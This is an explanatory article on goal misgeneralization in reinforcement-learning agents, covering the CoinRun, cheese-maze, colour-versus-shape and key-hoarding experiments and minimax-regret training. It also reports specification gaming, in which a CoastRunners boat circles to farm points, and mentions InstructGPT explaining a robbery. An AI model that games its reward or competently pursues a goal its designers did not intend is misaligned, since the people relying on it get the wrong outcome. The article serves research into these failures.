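# Goal misgeneralization in gridworld and 3D agents beyond CoinRun

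## What counts as skilful pursuit of the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine learning system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, even though the reward in training was correct. Researchers have studied it mostly in small game worlds, where they control everything a system encounters in training and can change one thing afterwards. Several are gridworlds, in which a character moves one cell at a time across a simulated floor of squares. Others are mazes and platform games, and one is a three-dimensional landscape.

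Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) published the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, taking the name from Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Shah's group described further cases the same year, and Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) gave a plain-language account in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. Both groups had to distinguish a wrong goal from an ordinary breakdown, and the distinction is hard to draw.

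### How an agent comes by its behaviour

An agent is the thing that acts in such a world, such as the mouse in a maze or the figure on a platform. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action, and gets a number called the reward. Its policy is the function that maps its observations to actions. In the cases discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights.

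Designers express what they want through the reward. They might give 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. An episode is one run of the game, from the start until some event ends it. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards over the episode, usually with later ones counting for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so a two-step detour lowers the return only slightly.

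Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with a high return. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) separates methods that use a model of the environment from model-free methods, which look for a good policy by trial and error alone. Langosco and colleagues used a model-free method called proximal policy optimization. The agent plays with some randomness in its choices, and one part of its network, the critic, estimates the return to expect from each situation. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that another part, the actor, becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more than the critic estimated and less likely to repeat those that led to less. Their training runs typically lasted 200 million steps and used 100,000 randomly generated levels.

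Training favours whatever behaviour earned reward in the levels the agent played, and nobody writes a goal into the network. In most published cases, the weights stay fixed after training, so the reward then only measures the agent's performance.

A proxy is a goal that is correlated with the intended goal in training but may not be later. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) sort game levels into two kinds. On a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so training there never favours the intended goal over the proxy. On a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns less than the maximum reward under the intended goal. A distribution shift is any change between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets afterwards.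 The shift to worry about is from mostly non-distinguishing levels to mostly distinguishing ones.

Scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and let a fraction α of training levels be distinguishing. A policy that always follows the proxy loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so suppose it stops within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at this policy. If the policy is then run on levels of which a fraction β are distinguishing, and it loses more than C on each of those, its average loss is more than βC. Abdel Sadek and colleagues present this only as a proof that the failure is possible. Whether it happens depends on which patterns the network and the algorithm learn most readily. Langosco and colleagues expect those to be proxies that have simpler features than the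 intended goal or that the agent meets more often.

### A dog, a newspaper and three kinds of failure

Suppose a dog earns a biscuit every morning for bringing in the newspaper, which always lies on the doormat. After some months the dog is very good at this. It opens the door flap, picks the paper up without tearing it and carries it to the kitchen.

In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a dog has been trained with biscuits to bring the newspaper from the doormat to the kitchen. One day the newspaper lands on the lawn, and someone has dropped a glove on the mat. The dog goes out through the flap, picks up the glove gently and carries it to the kitchen, where it gets no biscuit. It fetches as skilfully as before, but it had learned to fetch whatever was on the mat, which until that day had always been the newspaper.

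On another day the step is icy, and the dog slides about, gives up and comes back with nothing. This is a capability failure because the dog loses its skill when the situation changes. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues show the same kind of failure in a game by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives.

Now suppose the dog discovers that the owner gives a biscuit for each delivery without checking, and it earns many biscuits by carrying the same newspaper out and in again all morning. Here the fault lies in the reward, and researchers call this reward misspecification or specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a well-known real example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The designers rewarded the game score, assuming it would track finishing the race. The trained boat instead circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they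 reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

An agent that exploits a faulty reward scores well on that reward, whereas a misgeneralizing agent scores badly on the reward that trained it. This is easy to check in a game, where the reward is a rule that anyone can apply to a new level. It is harder when people assign the reward. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a forum post from Shah's group, discusses InstructGPT, a language model that was trained on human ratings and would explain how to rob a grocery store. Classifying that behaviour requires knowing how the raters would have scored a polite refusal, and InstructGPT's developers could only guess that raters would have disagreed about the harmful answers. Game worlds avoid this problem, which is a good reason to look for clear cases there.

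Goal misgeneralization is harder to distinguish from capability failure in practice. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) gives an example of goal misgeneralization in which an agent is trained in a gridworld where the goal is always in the top right corner. When the goal or the patches of lava move, the agent gets stuck. This would be a fair example if the agent walked smoothly round the lava to the empty corner. Instead, it seems to have lost the skill, and its behaviour gives little evidence of what goal it has.

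### CoinRun, the reference case

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where it was in a random reachable place. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Recordings of the same test, which Shah's group put online as *coinrun videos*, show the agent still dodging monsters and obstacles, reaching the end and staying there without reward until time runs out. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so they were not completely indifferent to it. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

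### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a case where, after a distribution shift, an agent gets low reward because it still acts capably while appearing to optimize a different reward from the intended one. They call this other reward the behavioural objective; a plainer name is "learned goal". Their formal definition replaces "appearing to optimize" with a calculation that compares how well a goal-seeking model and a purely rule-following model explain the agent's path.

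Shah's group starts from the same idea, that an agent's capabilities carry over to a new situation but its goal does not. The group's technical paper adds the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in that situation. Suppose a dog sent to fetch a newspaper brings back a glove. If the newspaper had landed behind a fence too high to jump, we could infer much less from the glove about what the dog was after. CoinRun clearly meets the condition, because an agent that can cross the whole level can usually reach a coin partway along it.

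Shah and colleagues set three requirements for a convincing example. The system must behave well in training and badly in the new situation, it must visibly keep skills it learned, and one must be able to attribute to it a goal that it achieves nearly as well as possible. They left out one candidate because it did not meet the last requirement. They had suspected that a language model trained on news might come to treat stating real-world facts as important, and so would invent some when summarizing essays that contained none. The model did sometimes invent facts, but *More examples of goal misgeneralization* reports that overall it seemed to be doing odd things rather than competently pursuing a goal.

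Crediting a system with a goal is also the least precise part of both definitions. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out that one can find an objective for anything, even a bottle cap, which succeeds perfectly at behaving like a bottle cap. So the goal must be one that the system's behaviour could have failed to fit. Even then, several goals may fit equally well. Langosco and colleagues admit that "go to the tall wall" would explain much of what "go right" explains in CoinRun, and they consider it enough that some plausible proxy exists.

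Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go much further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, concluding that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a network's internals. For example, a mouse's behaviour in one maze does not settle whether it wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. On their view, attributing a goal to a system only indicates how well a chosen formal model fits that system.

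That may be right, but some descriptions fit better than others, and one that predicts new behaviour is better supported than one made up afterwards. There is some evidence that descriptions of an agent's goals can predict new behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects that they had not had to choose between in training. The researchers used some of the pairs to fit a single score for each object per agent. In about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, even though training had not required such consistency.

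### Planning, reacting and searching inside

An agent described as "pursuing" a goal may not look ahead, although the word suggests that it does. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, offer a workable test. An agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses the result to guide what it does. A reactive policy maps what it sees to an action by learned rules, such as "when a gap comes up on the right, jump", without comparing possible futures. Enough good rules can carry an agent across a level as smoothly as a plan would, so watching it succeed does not show whether it plans. The training method does not show this either. "Model-free" means that the designers supplied no separate model of the world for the agent to plan with, but a network may still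 learn to look ahead, as Bush and colleagues found in one agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

Hubinger and colleagues use a stronger notion. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is also such a search, through possible settings of the weights. If it produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is called a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the reward used to train it. Mesa-optimizers are defined by their internal structure rather than their behaviour.

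Neither definition of goal misgeneralization requires the agent to represent a goal internally. Both are based on behaviour, so a purely reactive policy can satisfy them. Langosco and colleagues state that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, and that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. Saying that the CoinRun agent has learned the goal of going right describes what it does on the new levels, without claiming that the network represents "right" as something to aim for.

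Whether an agent plans or only reacts still affects how we should expect it to behave in new situations. An agent that searches for ways to reach a wrong goal could find a new route when the old one is blocked, while a bundle of reactions is likely to fail once the familiar cues are gone. Hubinger and colleagues accordingly expect a mesa-optimizer to hold to its own objective more robustly under distribution shift. So even a case that meets both definitions leaves open how much planning the agent plausibly did, and how strongly the measurements support a competently pursued wrong goal over a habit or a partly broken skill.

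## Maze agents that go to a place or a colour instead of the target

It is easier to see what an agent is heading for in a maze than in CoinRun. The agent only moves up, down, left and right, with no enemies to dodge or gaps to jump, so the place where it ends up shows fairly well where it was going. Langosco and colleagues ran two maze experiments alongside their work on CoinRun. In one, the agent learned to go to a corner where its target had always been. In the other, it went to an object that had the colour of its training target but a different shape. Later researchers rebuilt both experiments, and their results strengthen the evidence that the first agent was heading for the corner but weaken the evidence that the second was following colour.

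### Cheese that always lies in the corner

Both experiments use Maze, which, like CoinRun, belongs to Procgen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels. The agent is a mouse that has to reach a piece of cheese. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and chooses its move from that picture alone, because its network has no memory of earlier ones.

In the original game, the cheese is placed at random. Following an idea from Evan Hubinger, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, then tested it in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner.

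In the training mazes, the same route led to the corner and the cheese, but going to the corner was probably easier to learn. The corner is always up and to the right, whereas a mouse that goes to the cheese must first find a small object in the image.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the preference for the corner fades when the cheese moves about in training. They placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and varied the region's size from 1, where the cheese is always in the corner itself, to 16. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner no longer marked the cheese exactly. A mixed rule of heading for the upper right, then going to the cheese once it is near, may explain part of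 the result. Such a rule works well while the cheese stays in the region and fails badly only when the cheese is far outside it.

A mouse could also score low in the test mazes because it got lost. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked for this in their own version of the game, Cheese in the Corner. The maze is a 13-by-13 grid with walls on about a quarter of its cells, and the cheese is usually in the top left corner. The agent receives three grids of yes-or-no values marking the walls, the mouse and the cheese, rather than a picture, so the cheese cannot be too small or too faint to notice.

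The researchers tested the trained agents in mazes with randomly placed cheese. They scored them once by the true reward and once by a reward of 1 for reaching the corner, which the researchers had never used in training. Where agents did badly at reaching the cheese, they did well at reaching the corner. They also did well in mazes that had the cheese in the corner. So the agents could still navigate, and were using that skill to get to the corner.

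### How often the cheese has to move

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two training methods to see which better prevents this failure. The standard method maximizes the average return over the training mazes. A maze is usually a distinguishing level if the mouse can reach cheese that lies away from the corner, because a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there earns nothing. The researchers prove (Theorem 1) that training can stop at a proxy-following policy when such levels are rare enough.

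Suppose there are 1,000 training mazes and the best possible policy gets a return of 0.9 in each. The cheese is in the corner in 990 mazes and elsewhere in the other 10. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets 0.9 in the 990 mazes and 0 in the other 10, for an average of 0.891, which is only 0.009 below the best possible. If training stops once a policy is within 0.01 of the best average, it could stop with this mouse. If the mouse is then placed only in mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, it gets 0 in each, while the best policy gets 0.9. This failure barely lowers the training average because each kind of maze is weighted by how often it appears in training.

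The alternative is to train against the worst case. A policy's regret in a maze is the highest return any policy could get there minus the policy's own return. In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses the mix of mazes that gives the current policy the highest average regret, and training looks for a policy that minimizes this maximum regret.

In the example, the adversary would pick only the 10 mazes with moved cheese, raising the corner-seeking mouse's regret from 0.009 to 0.9. A mouse that takes the shortest way to the cheese has no regret in any maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that has an average regret of at most 0.01 on every mix of mazes, including any it meets after training. This guarantee, Theorem 2, rules out goal misgeneralization, unlike training on the average.

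The guarantee holds only if the adversary can produce the distinguishing levels and the reward is correct in them. It is weaker if the agent cannot observe everything that matters about the level.

Maximizing regret also matters because an adversary that looked for mazes with low returns would choose ones where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such an adversary, about 80 percent of the mazes it collected in most training runs were unsolvable, compared with about 18 percent of the mazes that the ordinary generator produced with the cheese in the corner. The agents did not learn to handle even the standard mazes. Using regret avoids this problem because no policy could have done better in an unsolvable maze.

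To find out when goal misgeneralization happens, the researchers varied the share of training mazes with randomly placed cheese from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training on a fixed mix, the agents misgeneralized until the share reached about 10 percent. The agents trained for 200 million steps and an episode lasted at most 128, so at a share of 1 percent an agent went through more than 15,000 episodes with randomly placed cheese and still learned to go to the corner. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the failure, so the threshold in one game does not reliably predict the threshold in another.

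The researchers also took one trained agent from each setting, kept the walls and starting point fixed, and moved the cheese through 122 positions. As the share of randomly placed cheese in training rose, the agents generally collected it from more positions, but some still missed it in certain places. Agents trained between the two extremes pursued the cheese in some positions and not in others, so "go to the corner" describes them only roughly.

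Two practical methods approximate the adversary. One estimates the regret of the levels it samples, stores those with the highest regret and trains the agent on them again. The other also makes small changes to the stored levels. Both methods trained agents to go to the cheese when only 1 percent of the sampled mazes had the cheese in a random place, and some versions worked with fewer such mazes.

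Storing levels cannot help if no level ever has the cheese outside the corner. But the second method prevented the failure when its changes to levels could move the cheese, even though the generator put the cheese in the corner of every maze.

### Cheese on a dish

In a second game, Cheese on a Dish, the proxy is a dish. The agent is again rewarded for reaching the cheese, but in most training mazes the cheese and the dish share a cell. In the test mazes they are usually apart, and reaching either one ends the episode. Ordinary training produced agents that went for the cheese when the two were apart in at least about 1 percent of the training mazes.

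At a share of 0.1 percent, the agents gradually stopped going to the dish as training continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of training did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The researchers had deliberately made the dish easy to learn by marking it in six identical grids of the agent's observation and the cheese in only one. When they used only one dish grid, ordinary training became fairly resistant to the failure, even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding copies made the agents much more likely to go for the dish.

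The maze and the reward were the same in these versions, but changing how the observation presented an object changed which object the agent learned to pursue. The same thing seems to have happened by accident in the colour experiment.

### A yellow gem or a red line

In their second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line and put it in a random place in every training maze so that position would give no clue. Instead of the yellow line, the test mazes contained a yellow gem, which matched the training target in colour, and a red diagonal line, which matched it in shape.

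The mouse occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went for the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

It is debatable whether this was a failure, because the training reward was for reaching a yellow line and does not determine what the mouse should do when there isn't one. Langosco and colleagues call the behaviour goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines. If the designers had wanted yellow things, the same behaviour would have been correct. The corner experiment does not have this ambiguity, since the cheese was the target throughout.

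The 89 percent figure also has a technical weakness. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) started from the original code and examined the images the agent receives. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before passing it to the network. In the largest mazes, which are 25 by 25 cells, each cell is then two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished from the smaller image about half the time, and the gem about 20 percent of the time. When an object remained, it was one to four coloured pixels.

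So in roughly half of the tests the mouse could not see the red line, and going to the gem was hardly a choice between colour and shape. The original drawings also differed in small ways; for example, the red line had a few yellow pixels.

### Finding the target through one colour channel

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a cleaner version in which the maze always has 5 by 5 cells and no dead ends, so the mouse can reach either object without crossing the other. The objects have pure colours, and the agent can see their shapes. Training one agent took about 40 minutes on a GPU, compared with about 40 hours for the original, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

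The researchers trained the agents in groups of 100 or more. Within each group, the agents differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the training levels. Each agent then played 1,000 new mazes for every pair of objects. The researchers used average episode length to check whether an agent had kept its skill, since a trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object and a randomly moving one about 96.

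To measure preference, the researchers counted how often the agent reached one object before the other. The agent may step on an object by accident. When the researchers made one of the two objects invisible, the agent still reached it first about 20 percent of the time, so they treated a rate of 80 percent as a full preference.

The first test reproduced the original result. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents kept their skill and strongly preferred the gem, although several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents, all trained to reach a yellow line, went for the green line. If they had simply preferred yellow, they should have kept choosing the gem.

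This can be explained by how a computer stores colour. Each pixel consists of three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue, and the network receives them as three separate images, or channels. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so a yellow line appears in both the red and green channels, and a network can learn to find it through either.

In a maze with a black background, a red line is invisible to a mouse that has come to rely on the green channel, so the mouse goes to the yellow gem. A green line looks the same in that channel as the yellow line did in training, so the mouse goes to the line. A mouse that relies on the red channel should do the opposite in both tests.

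| Channel the agent relies on | Choice between a red line and a yellow gem | Choice between a green line and a yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Both are visible, and the line looks as it did in training | Only the gem is visible |
| Green | Only the gem is visible | Both are visible, and the line looks as it did in training |

Several results support this account. The first mazes had textured backgrounds whose colours were unevenly spread over the three channels, which could make one channel more useful than another. When the researchers trained 100 new agents with all-black backgrounds, the results for the red line and the green line became much more alike. About as many agents preferred the red line as the green line when given a choice between them. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that these agents used both channels.

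The account also predicts that agents with a stronger preference for green lines over red ones should more strongly prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to, with an R² of 0.56, meaning that the first preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the second. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer fit.

The account does not cover one of their own results. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the target. They expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, because the yellow line looks the same as the red one in the red channel. About half went for the gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

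A few agents behaved unlike all the others. One agent trained on the yellow line preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, as if it had learned something about shape. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Langosco and colleagues had found consistent behaviour across several seeds, but noticing an exception this rare takes hundreds of runs.

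### Is "prefers yellow" a goal or a detector?

"Goes to whatever shows up in the green channel" describes many of these agents better than "prefers yellow", because it also predicts what they do when the line is green. But it sounds more like a way of recognizing something than a goal. One could say that such an agent has the goal of reaching things that are bright in the green channel, or that it still has the right goal, reaching the line, and mistakes the gem for it.

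A dog that fetches the newspaper may one day bring in a white towel, either because it likes fetching white things or because it mistook the towel for the newspaper. If it sniffs the towel, drops it and goes back for the paper, it had made a mistake. The mouse in the simplified mazes has no chance to correct itself this way, because touching either object ends the episode. Training also only requires the network to turn pictures into moves that earn reward, so the network need not have separate parts for recognizing the target and pursuing it.

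The colour experiment is weaker evidence of a wrong goal than the corner experiment. Most agents in the red-line test still reached an object quickly, so they had not lost the ability to navigate, though the designers may not have intended them to reach that object. But the gem shares visible features with the training target, and mistaken recognition explains the behaviour at least as well as a preference does. An empty corner contains no object that the mouse could mistake for cheese. A corner-seeking mouse may never have learned to respond to cheese at all, but that would make it even clearer that the mouse is heading for a place.

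### Agents that go by shape

Brown and Young studied the same kind of choice with many more objects and found that shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Their mazes were 8 by 8 cells. In training, the target was a cross, plus, diamond or ring in red, blue or black, which gives 12 possible targets. They trained 12 agents on one target each, then trained copies of these agents on a second target, which was always red or black. This produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108.

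The target was the only object in these training mazes, so an agent that went to any object would have earned full reward. The reward therefore did not determine which of two objects the agent would choose. The tests added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair.

The scores that predicted about 90 percent of these choices work like chess ratings. The difference between two objects' scores gives the probability that the agent will reach one before the other. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest, leaving out near-ties. The 90 percent is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, including some trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

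A single ranking can predict choices this well only if the choices are fairly consistent. No set of scores would fit an agent that usually took a cross over a ring, a ring over a diamond and a diamond over a cross. The result does not show that the network stores such a ranking.

To compare features, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that shared a colour or a shape. Shape usually had more influence than colour, and crosses had the most of all. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence. The walls were also black, so colour was little help in finding a black target, and this alone pushes the average towards shape.

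Preferences from the first round of training often survived the second. An agent trained first to reach a blue diamond and then to reach a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Since the second round contained no blue objects or diamonds, it did not train the agent to stop going to them.

When the two targets shared a feature, the first round of training also limited what the agent learned in the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross became more strongly drawn to red, but was much less drawn to crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. It could already find the new target by its colour, so it had little need to learn the shape.

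Brown and Young also built a small mathematical model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. A version that used only the last round of training did clearly worse than the full model, while a version that ignored the order of the rounds did almost as well. Earlier rounds therefore had a considerable effect on the agent's preferences, and the order of the rounds had less.

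This seems to contradict the experiments with the yellow line, but differences between the set-ups could explain it. The most obvious difference is the size of the objects. Brown and Young drew each cell at 16 by 16 pixels in a 128 by 128 picture, so a cross looked different from a ring. In the original experiment with the gem, an object might be one to four pixels, so it had hardly any visible shape. Object size cannot be the whole explanation, because the shapes were also visible in the simplified mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek.

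The colours also differ. Yellow uses both the red and green channels, so a yellow target shares one channel with red objects and the other with green objects, and an agent can learn to rely on either. Some of the yellow-line agents' apparent preference for colour or shape came from this overlap. Brown and Young's red, blue and green each use a single channel, so they do not overlap.

Brown and Young connect their result to earlier findings that convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, tend to classify things by shape. However, the agents that chose the yellow gem also had convolutional networks, though of a different design. Each of Brown and Young's agents was trained with only one random seed, and the work on colour channels showed that the seed alone can reverse a preference. Brown and Young partly make up for this by using many combinations of targets, since a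 pattern that holds across dozens of agents is unlikely to be due to a single seed.

Neither study varied object size, colours and network one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. Neither is enough to conclude that maze agents in general go by colour or by shape.

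## Agents that collect more keys than they can use

In the cheese experiments, the proxy was a place or an object that happened to coincide with the target. A proxy can also be a means of reaching the target. An agent that needs keys to unlock chests may keep collecting them after it has more than it can use. This is harder to recognize as a wrong goal than running to an empty corner, because every competent agent in this game collects some keys.

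### Barnett's proposal

Matthew Barnett proposed the game in 2019, before anyone had trained an agent on it. The agent moves around a maze-like grid containing keys and chests. It picks up a key by stepping on it and can carry any number. If it steps on a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens, the key and the chest disappear, and the agent gets a reward. If it has no key, it can walk over the chest and nothing happens.

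Opening a chest uses up one key, and each chest can be opened only once. In a maze with K keys and C chests, the agent can therefore open at most min(K, C) chests. An extra key allows another opening only if K is less than C.

Barnett proposed training the agent only in mazes where chests far outnumber keys. Every key is then useful, and the agent hardly needs to look for chests because it nearly always runs into one on the way to the next key. Collecting as many keys as possible earns about as much reward as trying to open as many chests as possible, and it is a simpler goal. Barnett also suggested keeping training episodes short enough that the agent would almost never run out of keys to find.

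The test mazes would have many keys and few chests. Barnett expected the agent to spend its time collecting keys and earn little or no reward. He compared this to the human appetite for calories, which evolved when food was scarce and persists now that it is plentiful.

He suggested two ways of checking the result. One was to test the agent in a much larger maze than any in training. If it found its way around, collected many keys and opened few chests, it would clearly have kept its skills. The other was to write two programs by hand, one that collects keys as well as possible and one that opens chests as well as possible, and see which the trained agent resembles more.

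One commenter thought the agent would be more likely to hoard keys if it saw only the 5-by-5 area around it and remembered where it had been. An agent that saw the whole maze could more easily learn to go to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest, which also works when keys are plentiful. An agent with the narrow view has to explore, and taking every key it sees works well in training because it will usually have used the previous key by the time it finds another. When keys are plentiful, it would probably keep taking the ones in view instead of looking for chests.

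Barnett intended the game to produce a mesa-optimizer. Another commenter doubted that hoarding keys would be enough to show that one had appeared, since the agent's policy might be very simple.

### The agent that Koch and colleagues trained

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) first described the experiment in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues. They adapted the game from Heist, another Procgen game. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In both, the agent got a reward for each chest it opened.

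In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Koch and colleagues describe its learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

The 2022 version suggests that the agent may have learned this because the proxy is less sparse than the intended goal, meaning that the agent achieves it more often. This is true, since an agent cannot open more chests than it has picked up keys. But the difference is small in a maze full of chests, where a skilled agent soon uses each key it finds. It would matter mainly early in training, when an unskilled agent might pick up a key and never reach a chest. Barnett's reasoning seems to explain more. In the training mazes, an extra key always let the agent open another chest, so the agent had no experience of useless keys.

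### Reaching for the icons

The game shows the keys the agent is carrying as small icons in the top right corner of the screen. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these icons, leaving one or more chests unopened.

The agent already had the keys these icons represented, so it would have had no reason to go after them if its goal had been to own as many keys as possible. It acted more as if it had learned to move towards anything that looks like a key. This habit would seldom have caused trouble in training. Keys were scarce and the agent could soon spend them, so there were probably few icons on the screen at any time, and they did not stay long. In the test mazes, the agent could pick up many keys that it could not spend. Once it had collected the last key in the maze, the icons were also the only keys left on the screen.

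The agent's lack of memory may explain why it kept trying. When a wall stops it on the way to the corner, the next image is almost the same as the last, and the network has no record that the move just failed. An agent that planned a route first would find that no route leads to the icons.

The agent gets neither chests nor keys in these episodes, so they are partly capability failures. The agent may also have mistaken what it pursues for its target, as the mouse may have done with the yellow gem. The mistake is easier to see here because the agent keeps pressing towards something it can never reach, whereas touching the gem ended the episode.

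### What the published results leave out

Koch and colleagues write that the agent "routinely" collects all the keys first and "occasionally" goes for the icons. Neither version of the paper gives a number for either behaviour, although the 2022 version gives one for the yellow gem. The researchers published videos and a graph of the agent's average return, which was much lower in the test mazes than in training. They did not make the comparison with two scripted agents that Barnett had suggested.

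*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model agent told to reach a goal square in a gridworld. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. When it could choose between two paths, only one of which had a key, it picked up the key 67.3 percent of the time.

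The researchers suspect that the language model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this sometimes interfered with how it followed its instructions. So the cause may differ from the one Barnett had in mind. The counts are still useful because they can be compared with chance. If the two paths are otherwise equally good, an agent that ignores keys should take the one with the key about half the time, and 67.3 percent is clearly more than that.

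The only figures for the hoarding agent are its average returns, which have more than one possible explanation. Koch and colleagues give the ratio of keys to chests but not the totals. Suppose a training maze has 4 keys and 8 chests. A perfect agent can open 4 chests there, and also 4 in a test maze with 8 keys and 4 chests. But in a test maze with 4 keys and 2 chests, it can open only 2, so its return falls by half. Part of the drop could therefore come from the test mazes having fewer chests that can be opened.

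Even if the maximum is the same, the remaining chests are harder to find when there are fewer of them. A scripted chest-opener run in the same test mazes would have shown how much of the drop was due to the mazes and how much to the agent.

### The cost of opening a chest late

Koch and colleagues point out that collecting surplus keys brings the agent no benefit and lowers its discounted return. The loss is small, however. With their discount factor of 0.999, a reward that arrives n steps later is worth 0.999ⁿ times as much. Opening a chest 50 steps later therefore reduces the value of its reward by about 5 percent, and it takes a delay of almost 700 steps to halve it.

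The same calculation shows how little the training reward discouraged hoarding. Take a maze with 3 keys and many chests, and suppose that one agent spends each key as soon as it finds it, opening chests at steps 10, 20 and 30. Another agent collects all 3 keys first and then opens 3 nearby chests at steps 30, 33 and 36. Their returns are:

0.999¹⁰ + 0.999²⁰ + 0.999³⁰ ≈ 2.94

0.999³⁰ + 0.999³³ + 0.999³⁶ ≈ 2.90

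The second agent loses about 1.3 percent. Returns vary much more than that between mazes, depending on where the keys and chests are, so training would be slow to correct such a small fault. Collecting several keys before opening a chest can even be the best policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a short detour for more keys is worthwhile if it lets the agent open later chests early enough to make up for the slight delay in opening the next one.

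An agent loses far more return by never opening a chest than by opening it late. In the example, opening only 2 of the 3 chests would reduce the return by about a third. Whether the hoarding was a serious failure therefore depends mostly on what the agent did after it had collected all the keys.

### All the keys first, then all the chests

jbkjr and Langosco (2021) also described the experiment in a forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr is Jack Koch). A reader called adamShimi suggested another description of the agent: "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". When it didn't get stuck trying to reach its own inventory, the reader asked, did it go on to open all the chests?

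If the agent opened the chests after collecting the keys, it had kept something close to the intended goal but was pursuing it in an inefficient order. That order had barely reduced its reward in training and would reduce it by only a few percent in the test mazes, provided the agent had enough time to finish. This would be a much weaker example of goal misgeneralization than an agent that neglects the chests.

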